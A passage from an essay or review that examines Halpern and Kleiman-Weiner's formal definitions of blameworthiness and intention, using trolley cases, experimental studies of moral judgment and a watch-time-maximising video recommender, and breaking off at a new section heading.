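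The degree of blameworthiness relative to a′ is then

δ × (N − extra cost)/N

where the extra cost is c(a′) − c(a), or 0 if the alternative was cheaper. N is a number larger than the cost of any available act. The larger N is, the less the cost matters, and as N grows without limit the degree approaches δ.

Suppose the rescue is less drastic. Tom is stuck on a cliff and has a 90% chance of dying if Bob does nothing, but only a 10% chance if Bob climbs down to him, so δ = 0.8. The climb would lower Bob's utility by 30 units, mostly because he might break a leg. If N = 100, Bob's degree of blameworthiness for not climbing is 0.8 × 70/100 = 0.56. If N = 31, it is 0.8 × 1/31, or about 0.03.

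Suppose Bob could also have shouted for help, at a cost of 1, which would have lowered Tom's chance of dying to 60%. When an agent has several alternatives, the overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest of the degrees relative to each one.

| Alternative to doing nothing | δ | Extra cost | Degree if N = 100 | Degree if N = 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb down | 0.8 | 30 | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| Shout for help | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

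With N = 100, Bob's overall degree of blameworthiness is 0.56, because he should have climbed. With N = 31, it is 0.29, because he should at least have shouted. So N affects both how blameworthy Bob is and which alternative he is blamed for not taking.

### What could justify a choice of N

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the size of the reduction "somewhat subjective" and expect N to vary with the situation. In the formula, blameworthiness would fall to zero if the extra cost equalled N, so N can be read as the sacrifice that would excuse the agent completely. One could try to set N by asking how much morality or the law demands of someone in Bob's position. A lifeguard on duty would then have a higher N than a passer-by.

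Some evidence suggests that such duties matter to people. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* tested the path model of blame, a psychological theory in which blame for unintended harm depends on whether someone caused the harm, had an obligation to prevent it, and could have prevented it. When two parties differed on these factors, the factors reliably predicted which one mock jurors would find more at fault. They were much worse at predicting that parties who did not differ would get similar shares of fault. The definition of degree of blameworthiness has no separate term for obligation, so N would have to represent it.

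The rule that N must exceed every cost makes this interpretation awkward. Suppose N = 31 in the cliff case, just above the cost of the climb. Now give Bob another option, jumping off the cliff, which would cost him 90 and do nothing for Tom. N must now exceed 90, and if it is 91, Bob's degree of blameworthiness for not climbing rises from 0.03 to 0.54 merely because this useless option was added. A fixed N would avoid this, but the formula would then need a floor at zero for acts that cost more than N. With such a floor, Bob could be completely blameless in the original case, which the present formula does not allow.

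The result also depends on whose utility function measures the cost. Suppose a man would hate to miss a football match as much as most people would hate to break a leg. If the formula uses his own utilities, staying to watch the match reduces his blameworthiness as much as avoiding a broken leg would reduce theirs. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that people will disagree about what a "reasonable" person's utilities are.

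### Blame for one outcome at a time

In another of their examples, six people will die if the agent does not pull a lever. If the agent pulls it, five will still die, but the sixth will have only a 20% chance of dying. The agent does nothing. For the five deaths, δ = 1 − 1 = 0, so the agent is not blameworthy for them. For the sixth, δ = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. An agent is blameworthy for an outcome only if another option would have made that particular outcome less likely.

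The degree of blameworthiness is therefore not an overall judgment of the act. In the ordinary trolley problem, someone who pulls the lever has a degree of 1 for the death of the man on the side track, and the five lives saved do not reduce it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that many people would call this person responsible for the death but not to blame. The degree also doesn't depend on how bad the outcome is. Someone who knowingly breaks a vase and someone who knowingly kills a person can both have a degree of 1, so anyone deciding on a punishment would have to weigh the harm separately.

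Because δ measures the difference one agent expected to make, it is zero for harms the agent was certain would happen anyway, and often tiny for harms that many people cause together.

### Actual beliefs and reasonable beliefs

The value of δ depends on whether it is calculated from the agent's own beliefs or from reasonable ones. Suppose that, according to the drug warning the doctor never read, a heart patient has a 5% chance of dying without the drug and a 30% chance with it. The doctor thinks the drug is harmless, so δ is 0 by his own beliefs, but it is 0.25 by the probabilities in the warning. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use 0.25, and would treat the drunk driver in the same way.

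One could instead judge the doctor's earlier decision not to read the warning by what he believed at the time. But he might reasonably have thought that very few warnings would affect his next patient, so his degree of blameworthiness could be close to zero, which seems too lenient.

Calculating blameworthiness from reasonable beliefs gives the wrong answer in cases of malice. Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, observes that it is wrong to feed a guest a cake one believes is poisonous. If the cake is harmless and any sensible person would know it, the would-be poisoner's degree of blameworthiness is 0 using reasonable probabilities but 1 using the poisoner's own beliefs. Perhaps one should use whichever beliefs give the higher degree, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner don't propose a rule.

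Leaving the choice open makes the definition flexible, but two people can then agree on every fact, including what the doctor believed and what the warning contained, and one can get 0 and the other 0.25 without either making a mistake. The definition cannot settle a dispute about negligence, because such a dispute is largely about what the doctor should have known. It also causes trouble for a machine that has to choose an act, because the machine can calculate only with the probabilities it has. If it has failed to collect important information, someone else will have to notice.

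### Praise

The blameworthiness formula is a poor measure of praise when applied to good outcomes. Suppose Bob could shoot Tom but leaves him alone, and Tom lives. Compared with shooting him, Bob's choice raised Tom's chance of living from 0 to 1, so the formula would give Bob full credit for not committing murder.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore compare a praiseworthy act with a default act, usually doing nothing, instead of with the worst thing the agent could have done. Cost, which reduces blame, increases praise, because people admire a rescuer more for risking their life. To avoid rewarding wasted effort, they count only the cost of the least costly act that would have been at least as effective. They give no praise for unintended outcomes, although an agent can be blameworthy for them.

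Their formula for praise does not match their description of it. It gives at least 1 whenever the least costly equally effective act costs at least as much as the default, even if the act hardly helped. A version closer to their description would add (1 − δ) × (extra cost)/M to δ, where M has the same role as N. For a rescue with δ = 0.8, an extra cost of 30 and M = 100, this gives 0.86.

The definition requires intention for praise but not for blame, which is harder to reconcile with the evidence, because people seem to give intention more weight when they blame. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, review experiments in which intent increased blame for bad behaviour more than it increased praise for good behaviour. People also blamed agents much less for harm outside their control, but did not reduce praise in the same way for good results outside the agent's control.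 Intention still affected praise, since people praised acts with altruistic motives more than self-serving ones.

### Wrongness, blame and punishment

Hal and Peter drink beer at the same bar and drive home drunk on icy roads. Both lose control, and Hal hits a tree while Peter kills a girl playing in the snow. Cushman reported that in Massachusetts Hal could expect a $250 fine, while Peter faced between two and a half and 15 years in prison. If both men had the same information about the roads and their own condition, they have the same degree of blameworthiness for the death of a child, even though only Peter killed one.

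Cushman tested how far people's judgments depend on such luck. He wrote 64 short stories that varied whether an agent believed an act would hurt someone, wanted it to, and caused the harm. In one, Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding, and the partner either gets burned or happens to let go in time. Separate groups of 160 people rated how wrong the behaviour was, whether it was permissible, how much blame the agent deserved, or how much punishment. The table shows what percentage of the variation in average ratings each factor explained.

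| Question | Belief | Desire | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62 | 21 | 3 |
| Permissibility | 63 | 21 | 3 |
| Blame | 50 | 13 | 22 |
| Punishment | 38 | 30 | 20 |

The exact percentages depend on how strongly the stories varied each factor, but the difference between the top two rows and the bottom two is clear. Whether anyone got hurt hardly affected judgments of wrongness but affected blame and punishment a good deal. The degree of blameworthiness doesn't depend on the actual outcome, so it is closer to what people mean by "wrong" than by "blame". It still doesn't fully capture wrongness, because Jenny's desire to burn her partner makes no difference to δ.

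In a third experiment, Cushman took the stories in which nobody was hurt and added an injury with a different cause. Jenny tries to burn her partner, who lets go in time but then picks up a different piece of hot metal and gets burned. People blamed Jenny less and assigned her less punishment than when nobody was burned. Her beliefs and desires are the same in both versions, so no measure based only on them can explain the difference. Cushman's explanation is that people both assess the agent's state of mind and look for whoever caused the harm. When there is an injury and they find that Jenny didn't cause it, they blame her less.

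Later work suggests that bad outcomes do affect judgments partly by changing observers' beliefs. Kupfer and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Kneer and Machery in which people inferred greater negligence when the harm was more severe. Similarly, observers who know that the girl died may raise their estimate of the risk Peter should have foreseen. Hindsight can therefore raise δ in the formula, which is a problem for anyone who chooses "reasonable" probabilities after an accident. But Kneer and Machery also found that severe harm led to harsher punishment even after they controlled for perceived negligence, so better probabilities would not remove the whole effect.

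Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner cite Cushman in support of separating judgments about what the agent could expect from judgments about what happened. But they do not explain how to combine causation, blameworthiness and intention into one judgment of moral responsibility, which a theory of punishment would have to do.

### Learning the numbers from data

A computer can calculate the degree of blameworthiness fairly easily once someone has specified the possible causal settings, their probabilities and the utilities, but specifying these inputs is harder. In *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility*, Hammond and Belle (2018) tried to learn most of them from records of decisions.

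Each record is a list of yes-or-no variables for the context, the decision and usually the outcome. Their program uses these records to learn a "probabilistic sentential decision diagram", a compact representation of a probability distribution that also satisfies logical rules supplied by the user, such as that a train cannot be on both tracks. In the trolley experiment, the rules reduced the number of possible combinations of values from more than eight million to 180.

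The program can then estimate utilities on the assumption that people choose each option in proportion to its expected utility. If they choose one option twice as often as another, the program assigns it twice the expected utility. Finally, it calculates δ, the costs and the degree of blameworthiness.

Hammond and Belle (2021) add a small example in *Learning tractable probabilistic models for moral responsibility and blame*. Alfred goes back for his umbrella, which gives him a 50% chance of being late for work. Being on time is worth 2 to him, staying dry is worth 3, and there is a 50% chance of rain. His expected utility is 4 if he goes back and 3.5 if he doesn't, so not going back would lower his expected utility by 0.5. With N = 2, his degree of blameworthiness for being late is 0.5 × (2 − 0.5)/2 = 0.375.

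Here "cost" means the total loss of expected utility, including the chance of getting wet. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's action-cost variables were meant to separate the burden of an act from its other effects. In Hammond and Belle's trolley problems, the cost also includes other people's deaths, so the lives an act saves can reduce the blame for it. That may be closer to common sense, but it changes what N is used to weigh.

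They tested the program on three sets of data:

- **Lung cancer:** 100,000 artificial cases, generated from a published model of diagnosis and treatment. The program recovered the recommended decisions and gave much lower utility to outcomes in which the patient died.
- **Teamwork:** 7,446 records from a game in which more than 1,000 people assigned tasks to virtual workers. The players did not clearly favour the strategies that made them happier, so the data failed to support the assumption used to learn utilities.
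- **Trolley problems:** 360 survey answers about 30 scenarios. The program's most likely choice matched the majority's choice in every scenario.

In one trolley scenario, a hundred people are on the main track, and the group on the side track may be the agent's family. When the probability that it is the family rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the agent's degrees of blameworthiness change as one would expect. The degree for the family's deaths if the agent diverts the train rises from 0.264 to 0.554. The degree for the hundred deaths if the agent does nothing falls from 0.153 to 0.110, because diverting the train is now more likely to kill the family.

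The results are sensible, but they mostly show that the program can apply the formula to learned probabilities. Hammond and Belle never asked people how much blame the agents deserved, and they say that a proper test might require an extensive survey. They checked the trolley utilities against how often each character survived in the survey answers, but this is a weak check because the program had learned the utilities from those same answers. The user still had to choose the variables, the logical rules, the form of the utility function and N.

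The user also had to supply the causal assumptions. The program estimates the effect of a decision from past records, which works only if the records include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. If Alfred goes back only when he sees that his bus is late, and nobody recorded the bus, the program may attribute his lateness to the umbrella. In *Interventions and Counterfactuals in Tractable Probabilistic Models*, Papantonis and Belle (2020) asked whether the causal structure could be extracted from learned models of this kind. They found that it mostly could not, because with the conversions they studied, intervening on one of the original variables left the probabilities of the others unchanged, as if none of these variables affected another.

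*Knowledge representation and acquisition for ethical AI*, a later overview, still describes the work on learned moral models as preliminary. Language models can now give a verdict about blame from an ordinary description of a case, without anyone having to choose variables or N. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested how such verdicts changed when researchers added cues to a story, such as self-criticism by the narrator or other people's opinions. Cues that put the narrator at fault shifted the models towards blaming the narrator, while self-justification tended to backfire. Some of these shifts may be reasonable, since an admission of repeated bad behaviour is evidence. But the researchers could not separate the effect of the new evidence from the effect of its wording, whereas in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula a cue can change the result only by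 changing a probability, a cost or N.

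## The looped trolley track and the definition of intention

Suppose the side track in the trolley problem loops back to the main track just before the five people. The diverted trolley would still kill them if hitting the man on the loop did not stop it. An agent who pulls the lever kills one person and saves five, just as on the ordinary side track. In both cases, pulling the lever is a but-for cause of the man's death, and the agent's degree of blameworthiness for his death is 1. Yet Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that people typically judge pulling the lever less permissible when there is a loop.

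The difference seems to be that the rescue on the loop works only because the man is there, whereas on the ordinary track it would work just as well if he were somewhere else.

### Ends, means and side effects

The usual explanation is the doctrine of double effect, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces to Thomas Aquinas's defence of killing in self-defence. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, explains it by distinguishing what people intend from what they merely foresee. People strictly intend only their ends and the means they choose to reach them, not other consequences, even ones they know will follow. According to the doctrine, causing a harm as a foreseen side effect is sometimes permissible when causing the same harm as an end or a means would be wrong.

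The doctrine permits foreseen but unintended harm only sometimes, because traditional versions also require the good effect to be important enough to justify the harm. Foot describes merchants who sold cooking oil they knew was poisonous. Nobody's death was part of their plan, but they were still murderers, and a defender of the doctrine can agree.

The trolley problem comes from the same essay. The driver of a runaway tram can steer towards one man instead of five. A judge can save five hostages from a mob by framing and executing an innocent man. Both exchange one life for five, but most people would excuse only the driver. Foot points out that if the man on the track escapes by clinging to the tunnel wall, the driver does not get out and kill him with a crowbar. The judge, however, has to kill his victim some other way if hanging him proves difficult.

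Foot came to prefer another explanation, that the duty not to injure people is stronger than the duty to help them. The driver will injure someone either way, while the judge would injure one person to help others. Her explanation doesn't obviously separate the two lever cases, because the agent at the switchboard injures one person to help five on either track. The doctrine of double effect does separate them, if we can say what the agent intends.

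### Acts, variables and outcomes

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention in three steps, starting with the act itself. An agent intended an act if they performed it, had at least one alternative, and expected at least as much utility from it as from any alternative.

This condition handles an old puzzle about accidents. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, and the thought agitates him so much that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis had no reason to expect this and would have preferred not to hit a stranger, so he did not intend to run the man over. But the condition is too strict for cases of weakness of will. Someone who thinks it would be better not to smoke another cigarette but lights one anyway presumably intends to light it.

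The second step defines what it means to intend to affect a variable. It starts from the basic test of whether the agent would still have a reason for the act if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. A second story about Louis shows why that test needs refining. Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, will have lunch with Sibella. Rufus's death is worth 100 units of utility to Louis, and Sibella's is worth nothing. Jail would reduce his utility by 200, but suppose he is sure that he will get away with it.

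Planting the bomb is then worth 100. If Rufus were about to die of a heart attack, not planting it would also be worth 100, and Louis would have no reason to plant it. If Sibella alone were about to die, he would still have a reason. So he intends to affect whether Rufus dies, but not whether Sibella does.

Now suppose each death is worth 50 to him. Planting the bomb is still worth 100, and the table shows the value of not planting it.

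| Deaths guaranteed without the bomb | Louis cares only about Rufus | Louis wants both dead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Rufus | 100 | 50 |
| Sibella | 0 | 50 |
| Both | 100 | 100 |

In the last column, neither death on its own removes Louis's reason to plant the bomb. The basic test would imply that he intends neither death, although he wants both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore let several variables be fixed together. An agent who does *a* intends to affect every variable in a set O′ if two conditions hold:

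- **Sufficiency.** If the variables in O′ had the values that *a* would give them, some alternative would have at least as much expected utility as *a* actually has. In symbols, EU(a) ≤ max EU(a′, O′ ← the values under a), where a′ ranges over a "reference set" of alternatives, REF(a).
- **Minimality.** No smaller part of O′ is sufficient in this sense.

When Louis wants both Rufus and Sibella dead, the smallest sufficient set contains both deaths, so he intends to affect both. When he cares only about Rufus, the pair is still sufficient, but Rufus's death alone is too, so the minimality requirement excludes Sibella's death.

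The third step moves from intending to affect a variable to intending a particular value of it. Suppose a surgeon removes part of a cancerous lung because nothing else could save the patient, and the patient dies. The surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death. So an agent intends the outcome O = o only if the agent intends to affect O, thinks that the act could lead to o, and expects o to be at least as good as every other value of O that the act could produce. (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's printed formula for the last condition has the same value on both sides of the inequality, which is evidently a slip. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) gives the correct formula.) An agent can intend an outcome that does not happen, so Louis intends to kill Rufus even if the bomb fails to go off.

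The last condition is strict. Under this definition, someone who buys a lottery ticket intends only to win the jackpot, even though they would be happy with any large prize. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that "hopes" is a better word than "intends" when success is unlikely, and that several good outcomes might then count. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) keeps their second step and replaces the third.

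The definition also counts some side benefits as intended, and whether it does so can depend on the cost of the action, which seems odd. Suppose a woman drives to see a sick friend, which is worth 10 to her, and will enjoy a radio programme on the way, which is worth 2. If the drive costs her 1, the trip is worth 11 overall. Having the visit guaranteed without the drive would be worth only 10, so the smallest sufficient set includes the radio programme, and under the definition she intends to enjoy it. If petrol prices rise and the drive costs 3, the trip is worth 9, the visit alone is sufficient, and she no longer intends to enjoy the programme.

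Ashton raises a different worry with the example of a man who blows up his own plane to collect the insurance. To work out what he intends, we have to assign a value to his getting the payout without an explosion, which could not happen. With natural utilities, he intends the explosion and the payout but not the passengers' deaths. This is why criminal law has a separate category for virtually certain side effects.

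A machine would also have to search for the minimal set. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that this search is generally as hard as identifying actual causes, but point out that it becomes manageable if only a few outcomes matter to the agent.

### What the act is compared with

In their 2015 definition, Kleiman-Weiner and his colleagues compared an act with every alternative. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) identifies the reference set as an important difference in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's later version. They introduced the set because of cases like that of Daniel, a philanthropist who cares equally about schools and clinics. Each school or clinic he supports adds 1 to his utility, and running either of two programmes subtracts 1.

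| Choice | Schools | Clinics | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme 1 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Programme 2 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Daniel chooses programme 1, and it seems clear that he intends to support both schools and clinics. Comparing it with both alternatives, however, implies that he intends to support schools but not clinics. If the five schools were guaranteed, programme 2 would be worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, which is more than 8, so the schools are sufficient by themselves. The four clinics are not, because if they were guaranteed, programme 2 would be worth only 5 and doing nothing 4.

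The problem disappears if the reference set contains only doing nothing. Doing nothing is worth 5 if the schools are guaranteed, 4 if the clinics are, and 9 if both are. Only guaranteeing both removes his reason to act, so he intends both.

The choice of reference set can also depend on what is expected of the agent. In another example, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, instead of one that pays the same and pleases his parents. He intends both to earn the money and to impress her if the job is compared with not working, but only to impress her if it is compared with the other job, since he would have earned the money anyway.

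Sometimes the comparison must also include a moral option. Suppose an agent could save both Tom and Jim but saves George instead, because saving the other two would ruin a pair of new shoes. If we compare this only with doing nothing, the agent intends to save George but not to protect the shoes, since doing nothing would also have kept them clean. If we add the option of saving two people, the agent also intends to protect the shoes.

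These choices are reasonable, but they are made after looking at the answer one wants. The job example suggests a better defence, which is that "What did he intend?" often means "Why did he do this rather than that?" The answer should then change with the alternative, just as the answer to "Why did you take the train?" depends on whether the questioner was comparing it with driving or with staying at home. But a rule that forbids intended harm needs a single answer, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that people may disagree about the right reference set.

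### Hitting the man and killing him

To apply the definition to the loop, let TH be 1 if the trolley hits the man, D be 1 if he dies, and TS be 1 if the trolley stops before it reaches the five. Then

D = TH

TS = TH

If each life is worth 1, pulling the lever is worth 5 − 1 = 4 and doing nothing is worth 0. Suppose TH were fixed at 1, so that the trolley hit the man without anyone pulling the lever. He would die, the five would live, and doing nothing would also be worth 4. The agent therefore intends the trolley to hit him. If D were fixed at 1 instead, he would die but the trolley wouldn't stop. Doing nothing would be worth −1, so the agent would still have a reason to pull the lever and therefore does not intend the man's death.

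If we remove TH from the model and let the death itself stop the trolley, so that TS = D, then fixing D at 1 saves the five, and the agent does intend the man's death. The track and the agent's preferences are the same in both models. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say the second model is appropriate if the agent cannot imagine the trolley hitting the man without killing him.

Philosophers call this difficulty the "problem of closeness". Foot illustrates it with a party of cave explorers whose fat companion has become stuck in the mouth of the cave while the water rises behind him. If the others used their stick of dynamite, they could say that they did not want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". Foot finds this ridiculous, but asks how close a harm must be to the agent's aim to count as part of it. If a model has separate variables for removing the man from the opening and killing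 him, then under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition the explorers would not intend his death, because it does nothing to clear the way.

In *Morality and Consequences*, Bennett (1980) made a similar argument about a bomber who kills civilians to break the enemy's morale. The bomber needs the civilians only to look dead, so perhaps he doesn't intend them to be dead. The definition handles this case better because its result depends on the equations as well as the variables. If the civilians look dead because they are dead, then guaranteeing their deaths would guarantee the appearance and the loss of morale, and the bomber would have no reason to drop the bombs. He therefore intends the deaths. Bennett's argument would succeed only in a model where the blast produced the appearance of death separately from death itself.

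Still, many harms are by-products of the means in the same way as the death on the loop. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) describes someone who can stop an attacker only with a flame-thrower and claims to intend only to incapacitate him. In *The Closeness Problem*, Stuchlik (2021) sets out the general objection that intentions can be divided so finely that an agent hardly ever needs to intend harm. The doctrine would therefore permit far too much unless it had a criterion for when a harm is too close to count as a side effect. Such a criterion has proved extremely difficult to state.

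Ruling that anyone who intends an outcome also intends whatever always comes with it might avoid these problems, but it would be much worse, because side effects would then count as intended. For this reason, *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) treats it as a fault in a logic of intention if intending one thing automatically means intending everything it entails or is equivalent to. By this standard, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition handles the loop well. TH and D have the same value in every causal setting, but the agent still intends only one of them, because an intervention can separate them. The same feature is why the definition can recognise side effects and why it clears the explorers.

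Warren Quinn proposed another test, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It asks whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something in order to benefit from their involvement, and whether this harms them. The harm itself need not be useful. In a causal model, one could ask whether the agent intends to affect some variable that describes what happens to the victim, and whether that variable causes the harm. On the loop, the agent intends the trolley to hit the man, and that kills him, so the act fails the test whether or not the model has a separate variable for his death. But a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield others also fails it, and few people want to condemn him. Quinn required only that such acts bring a larger benefit than other acts that cause the same harm.

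Chappell (2013), in *What have I done?*, appeals instead to the ordinary shared understanding of what counts as doing a given act. If people generally regard driving a trolley into someone as killing him, the agent cannot avoid intending the death by thinking of it as separate from the collision. For a modeller, this would mean that the community, not the agent, chooses the variables. Neither reply has settled the matter. *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* combines two versions of the objection into a dilemma and argues that nobody has solved it.

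The finer model of the loop seems to describe the agent's plan correctly, and Foot's crowbar helps to show why. The agent would have a reason to stop the man from scrambling clear of the track, but no reason to kill him if he survived the collision. The agent is committed to the collision and not to the death, and a model with only one variable for both cannot represent this. The dependence on variables becomes a problem when a moral rule forbids only intended harm. An agent could then satisfy the rule by describing its plans in more detail, and a machine's designer could make the machine satisfy it by adding a variable. A rule like Quinn's, which also covers harm caused by an intended use of the victim, is harder to evade in this way.

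### The student's job

The next example is a problem for the definition of intention even without a moral rule. A student can study, which lowers her utility by 1, and she will then get good grades, which will get her a job. The grades and the job are worth 10 each. She surely intends to get both.

Studying is worth 19. If the grades were guaranteed, the job would follow and not studying would be worth 20, so guaranteeing the grades alone is enough to make her not study. If only the job were guaranteed, not studying would be worth 10, and she would still study for the grades. By the definition, she intends to get the grades but not the job.

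Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, who credit Beckers with the example, respond by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her. If the value is assigned to that feeling instead of the grades, guaranteeing both the feeling and the job makes not studying worth 20, while guaranteeing only one makes it worth 10. The two form a minimal set, so she intends both. She still intends the grades, because guaranteeing them would bring about the feeling and the job.

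This gives the right answer, but the original result is hard to defend as a description of how she sees her options. If the grades had no value apart from the job, studying would be worth 9 and guaranteeing the job would make not studying worth 10, so she would intend to get the job. She would stop intending it once she valued the grades themselves more than avoiding the work of studying, even though the job would still be worth 10 and she would still know that studying would get it for her. In the loop case, the two models represent two ways an agent might think about the collision, whereas here the extra variable corrects the mistake of using one variable for both something she wants for itself and a means to something else.

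### Hank and his brother

Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, tested the earlier version of the definition against people's judgments. Their influence diagrams have nodes for states of the world, decisions and utilities. The model first finds the plan with the highest expected utility and the best outcome that the agent can foresee from it. It then removes nodes from the diagram to find the smallest sets of foreseen outcomes whose removal would make a different plan best. The agent intends the outcomes in those sets.

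This definition gives the same answers as the later one on both the ordinary track and the loop, if the model treats hitting the man and killing him as separate events. The researchers also invented a track with two switches. One person is on the main track, five are on the side track, and nobody is on a branch off the side track. Throwing the first switch sends the trolley towards the five, which looks terrible unless the agent also intends to throw the second and divert it onto the empty branch. The model handles this case correctly because it evaluates the whole plan.

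Observers usually don't know what an agent wants, so the researchers added a model of how observers infer this. The model starts with a low probability that the agent wants to kill people and about an even chance that he values loved ones more than strangers, then updates these probabilities based on what he did. It predicts permissibility using a weighted average, with a weight of 0.8 on whether he intended harm and 0.2 on the difference between lives saved and lives lost.

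In the experiment, 100 people recruited online read about Hank, who throws a switch on an ordinary forked track. Each branch held one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother, in 11 combinations. Participants answered three yes-or-no questions: whether throwing the switch was permissible, whether Hank did it in order to kill those on the side track, and whether he did it in order not to kill those on the main track. They also rated whether he believed in valuing all lives equally or valuing only loved ones.

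People found throwing the switch more permissible the more people it saved and the fewer it killed. In every combination, they were more likely to say that Hank acted to save people than to say that he acted to kill them. They inferred an intention to kill most often when the switch killed at least as many people as it saved, or when it sent the trolley towards his brother. People mostly thought it wrong for Hank to sacrifice two strangers to save another stranger, but if he did it to save his brother, they tended to find it permissible and inferred that he put loved ones first.

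The model's predictions correlated 0.97 with the average answers, or 0.95 in a version with three adjustable parameters instead of five. This fit is impressive, but it is little evidence about means and side effects, because every track in the experiment was an ordinary fork, where the people on the side track could not help the rescue. Hank could intend their deaths only if he wanted them dead, so the experiment tested how people infer an agent's desires. For the loop, the researchers relied on earlier findings that people judge it less permissible, and they left the two-switch track for future experiments. No participant judged whether an agent on the loop intended the man's death or only the collision, which is the question that divides the two causal models.

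Other evidence supports the assumption that observers begin by expecting good intentions. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018), in *Presumed Innocent?*, told one group of people that an agent had diverted a train from five men to one, without saying why. Given a choice between two explanations, 59 out of 60 said that he did it to save the five. In this group, 72% called the act permissible, close to the 78% in a second group, who read that he meant to save the five. In a third group, who read that he meant to kill the one man, 49% called it permissible. The act and its results were identical, so intention affected people's judgments. But about half of the third group still found the act permissible, although a strict version of the doctrine of double effect would forbid it.

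### The chairman who did not care

A company's vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits and harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about the environment and only wants to make as much money as he can. The programme goes ahead and the environment suffers. Most people say the chairman harmed it intentionally. But when the philosopher Joshua Knobe changed "harm" to "help", most people said he had not helped it intentionally.

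Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the chairman intends neither the harm in one story nor the help in the other. He would have no reason to start the programme if the profits were guaranteed without it, but he would still have a reason if the effect on the environment were guaranteed instead.

Quillien and German (2021), in *A simple definition of 'intentionally'*, use causation to explain the difference. On their account, people think an agent did something intentionally to the extent that the agent's attitude towards it caused it in the normal way, through a decision. The attitude can be something other than a desire, such as indifference. People expect a chairman to care about the environment, so they imagine one who does. In the first story, that chairman would have stopped the programme, so the real chairman's indifference caused the harm. In the second, he would also have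 gone ahead, so the real chairman's indifference did not cause the help.

They gave the stories to 198 people, who rated their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 to 9.

| Statement | Harm | Help |
|---|---|---|
| The chairman did it intentionally | 7.26 | 3.06 |
| His not caring caused the result | 7.23 | 4.42 |

The two ratings moved together, as the account predicts, though the gap was larger for intention. Everyone answered the question about causation first, which might have influenced their second answer. In another study by the same researchers, the order varied and made no detectable difference. In that study, Alice is driving to buy a gun to kill Bob. When she recognises him in the road and runs him down, people strongly agreed that she killed him intentionally (6.78 out of 7). When she brakes too late and hits someone who turns out to be Bob, the rating fell to 2.76,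 and ratings of whether her desire caused his death fell from 6.17 to 3.48.

The causal account also covers luck. In one of Knobe's experiments, a poor shot wants to hit the bull's-eye, his hand slips, and the bullet hits it anyway. Only 28% of people said he hit it intentionally, compared with 79% for an expert who made a clean shot. *Luck and Intentional Action* argues that when an agent is lucky, the link between wanting the outcome and getting it looks too unreliable. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention cannot distinguish the two cases. It considers what an agent was trying to do, not how the result came about, so both marksmen count as having intended to hit the bull's-eye.

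Researchers disagree about how much the chairman's case reveals about intention. Proft, Dieball and Rakoczy (2019) found that differences in the attitude people take as the default best explained the judgments, and that changing this default changed the judgments as predicted. This fits Quillien and German's account well. *Understanding Side-Effect Intentionality Asymmetries* (2020) reports evidence that people interpret the questions about harming and helping differently. In *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?*, people who could choose among several descriptions of what an agent had done rarely called a bad side effect intentional, and said that the agent had brought it about "knowingly". If people mean "knowingly" when they call a side effect intentional, the chairman's case is a much weaker counterexample to the formal definition than it first appears.

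The chairman also poses a problem for the doctrine of double effect. If people call a harm intentional partly because they disapprove of it, the intention cannot explain the disapproval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an agent who diverts a trolley towards a workman to save a rare wildflower. Many people might say that this agent intended the workman's death, though they would not say so if the agent had diverted the trolley to save five lives. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition counts neither death as intended, because the death is no part of either agent's reason for acting. The first act is monstrous because a flower cannot justify a death, and the doctrine already covers that with a separate condition.

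## A video recommender and intention in trained systems

A video app picks a clip for each person who opens it, and its developers trained it to maximise watch time. Some viewers want comedy and others want drama. Sometimes a viewer falls asleep with the app running, and the clips play all night. The app receives its highest reward on those nights, although it cannot make anyone fall asleep.

Ward and colleagues, in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, use a case like this against the third step of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, which lets an agent intend only the best outcome its act could produce. Suppose an awake viewer watches for one hour if the clip suits them, and a sleeper's phone plays for eight. Eight hours is the best outcome, so under the definition the system intends the eight hours, which it cannot influence. It does not intend the one hour, which was its reason for choosing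 the clip. (This result requires the sleeper's viewing to be worth more. If the model records only whether clips played, the system intends them to play, and nothing in the definition excludes the sleepers.)

### Fixing outcomes only where they matter

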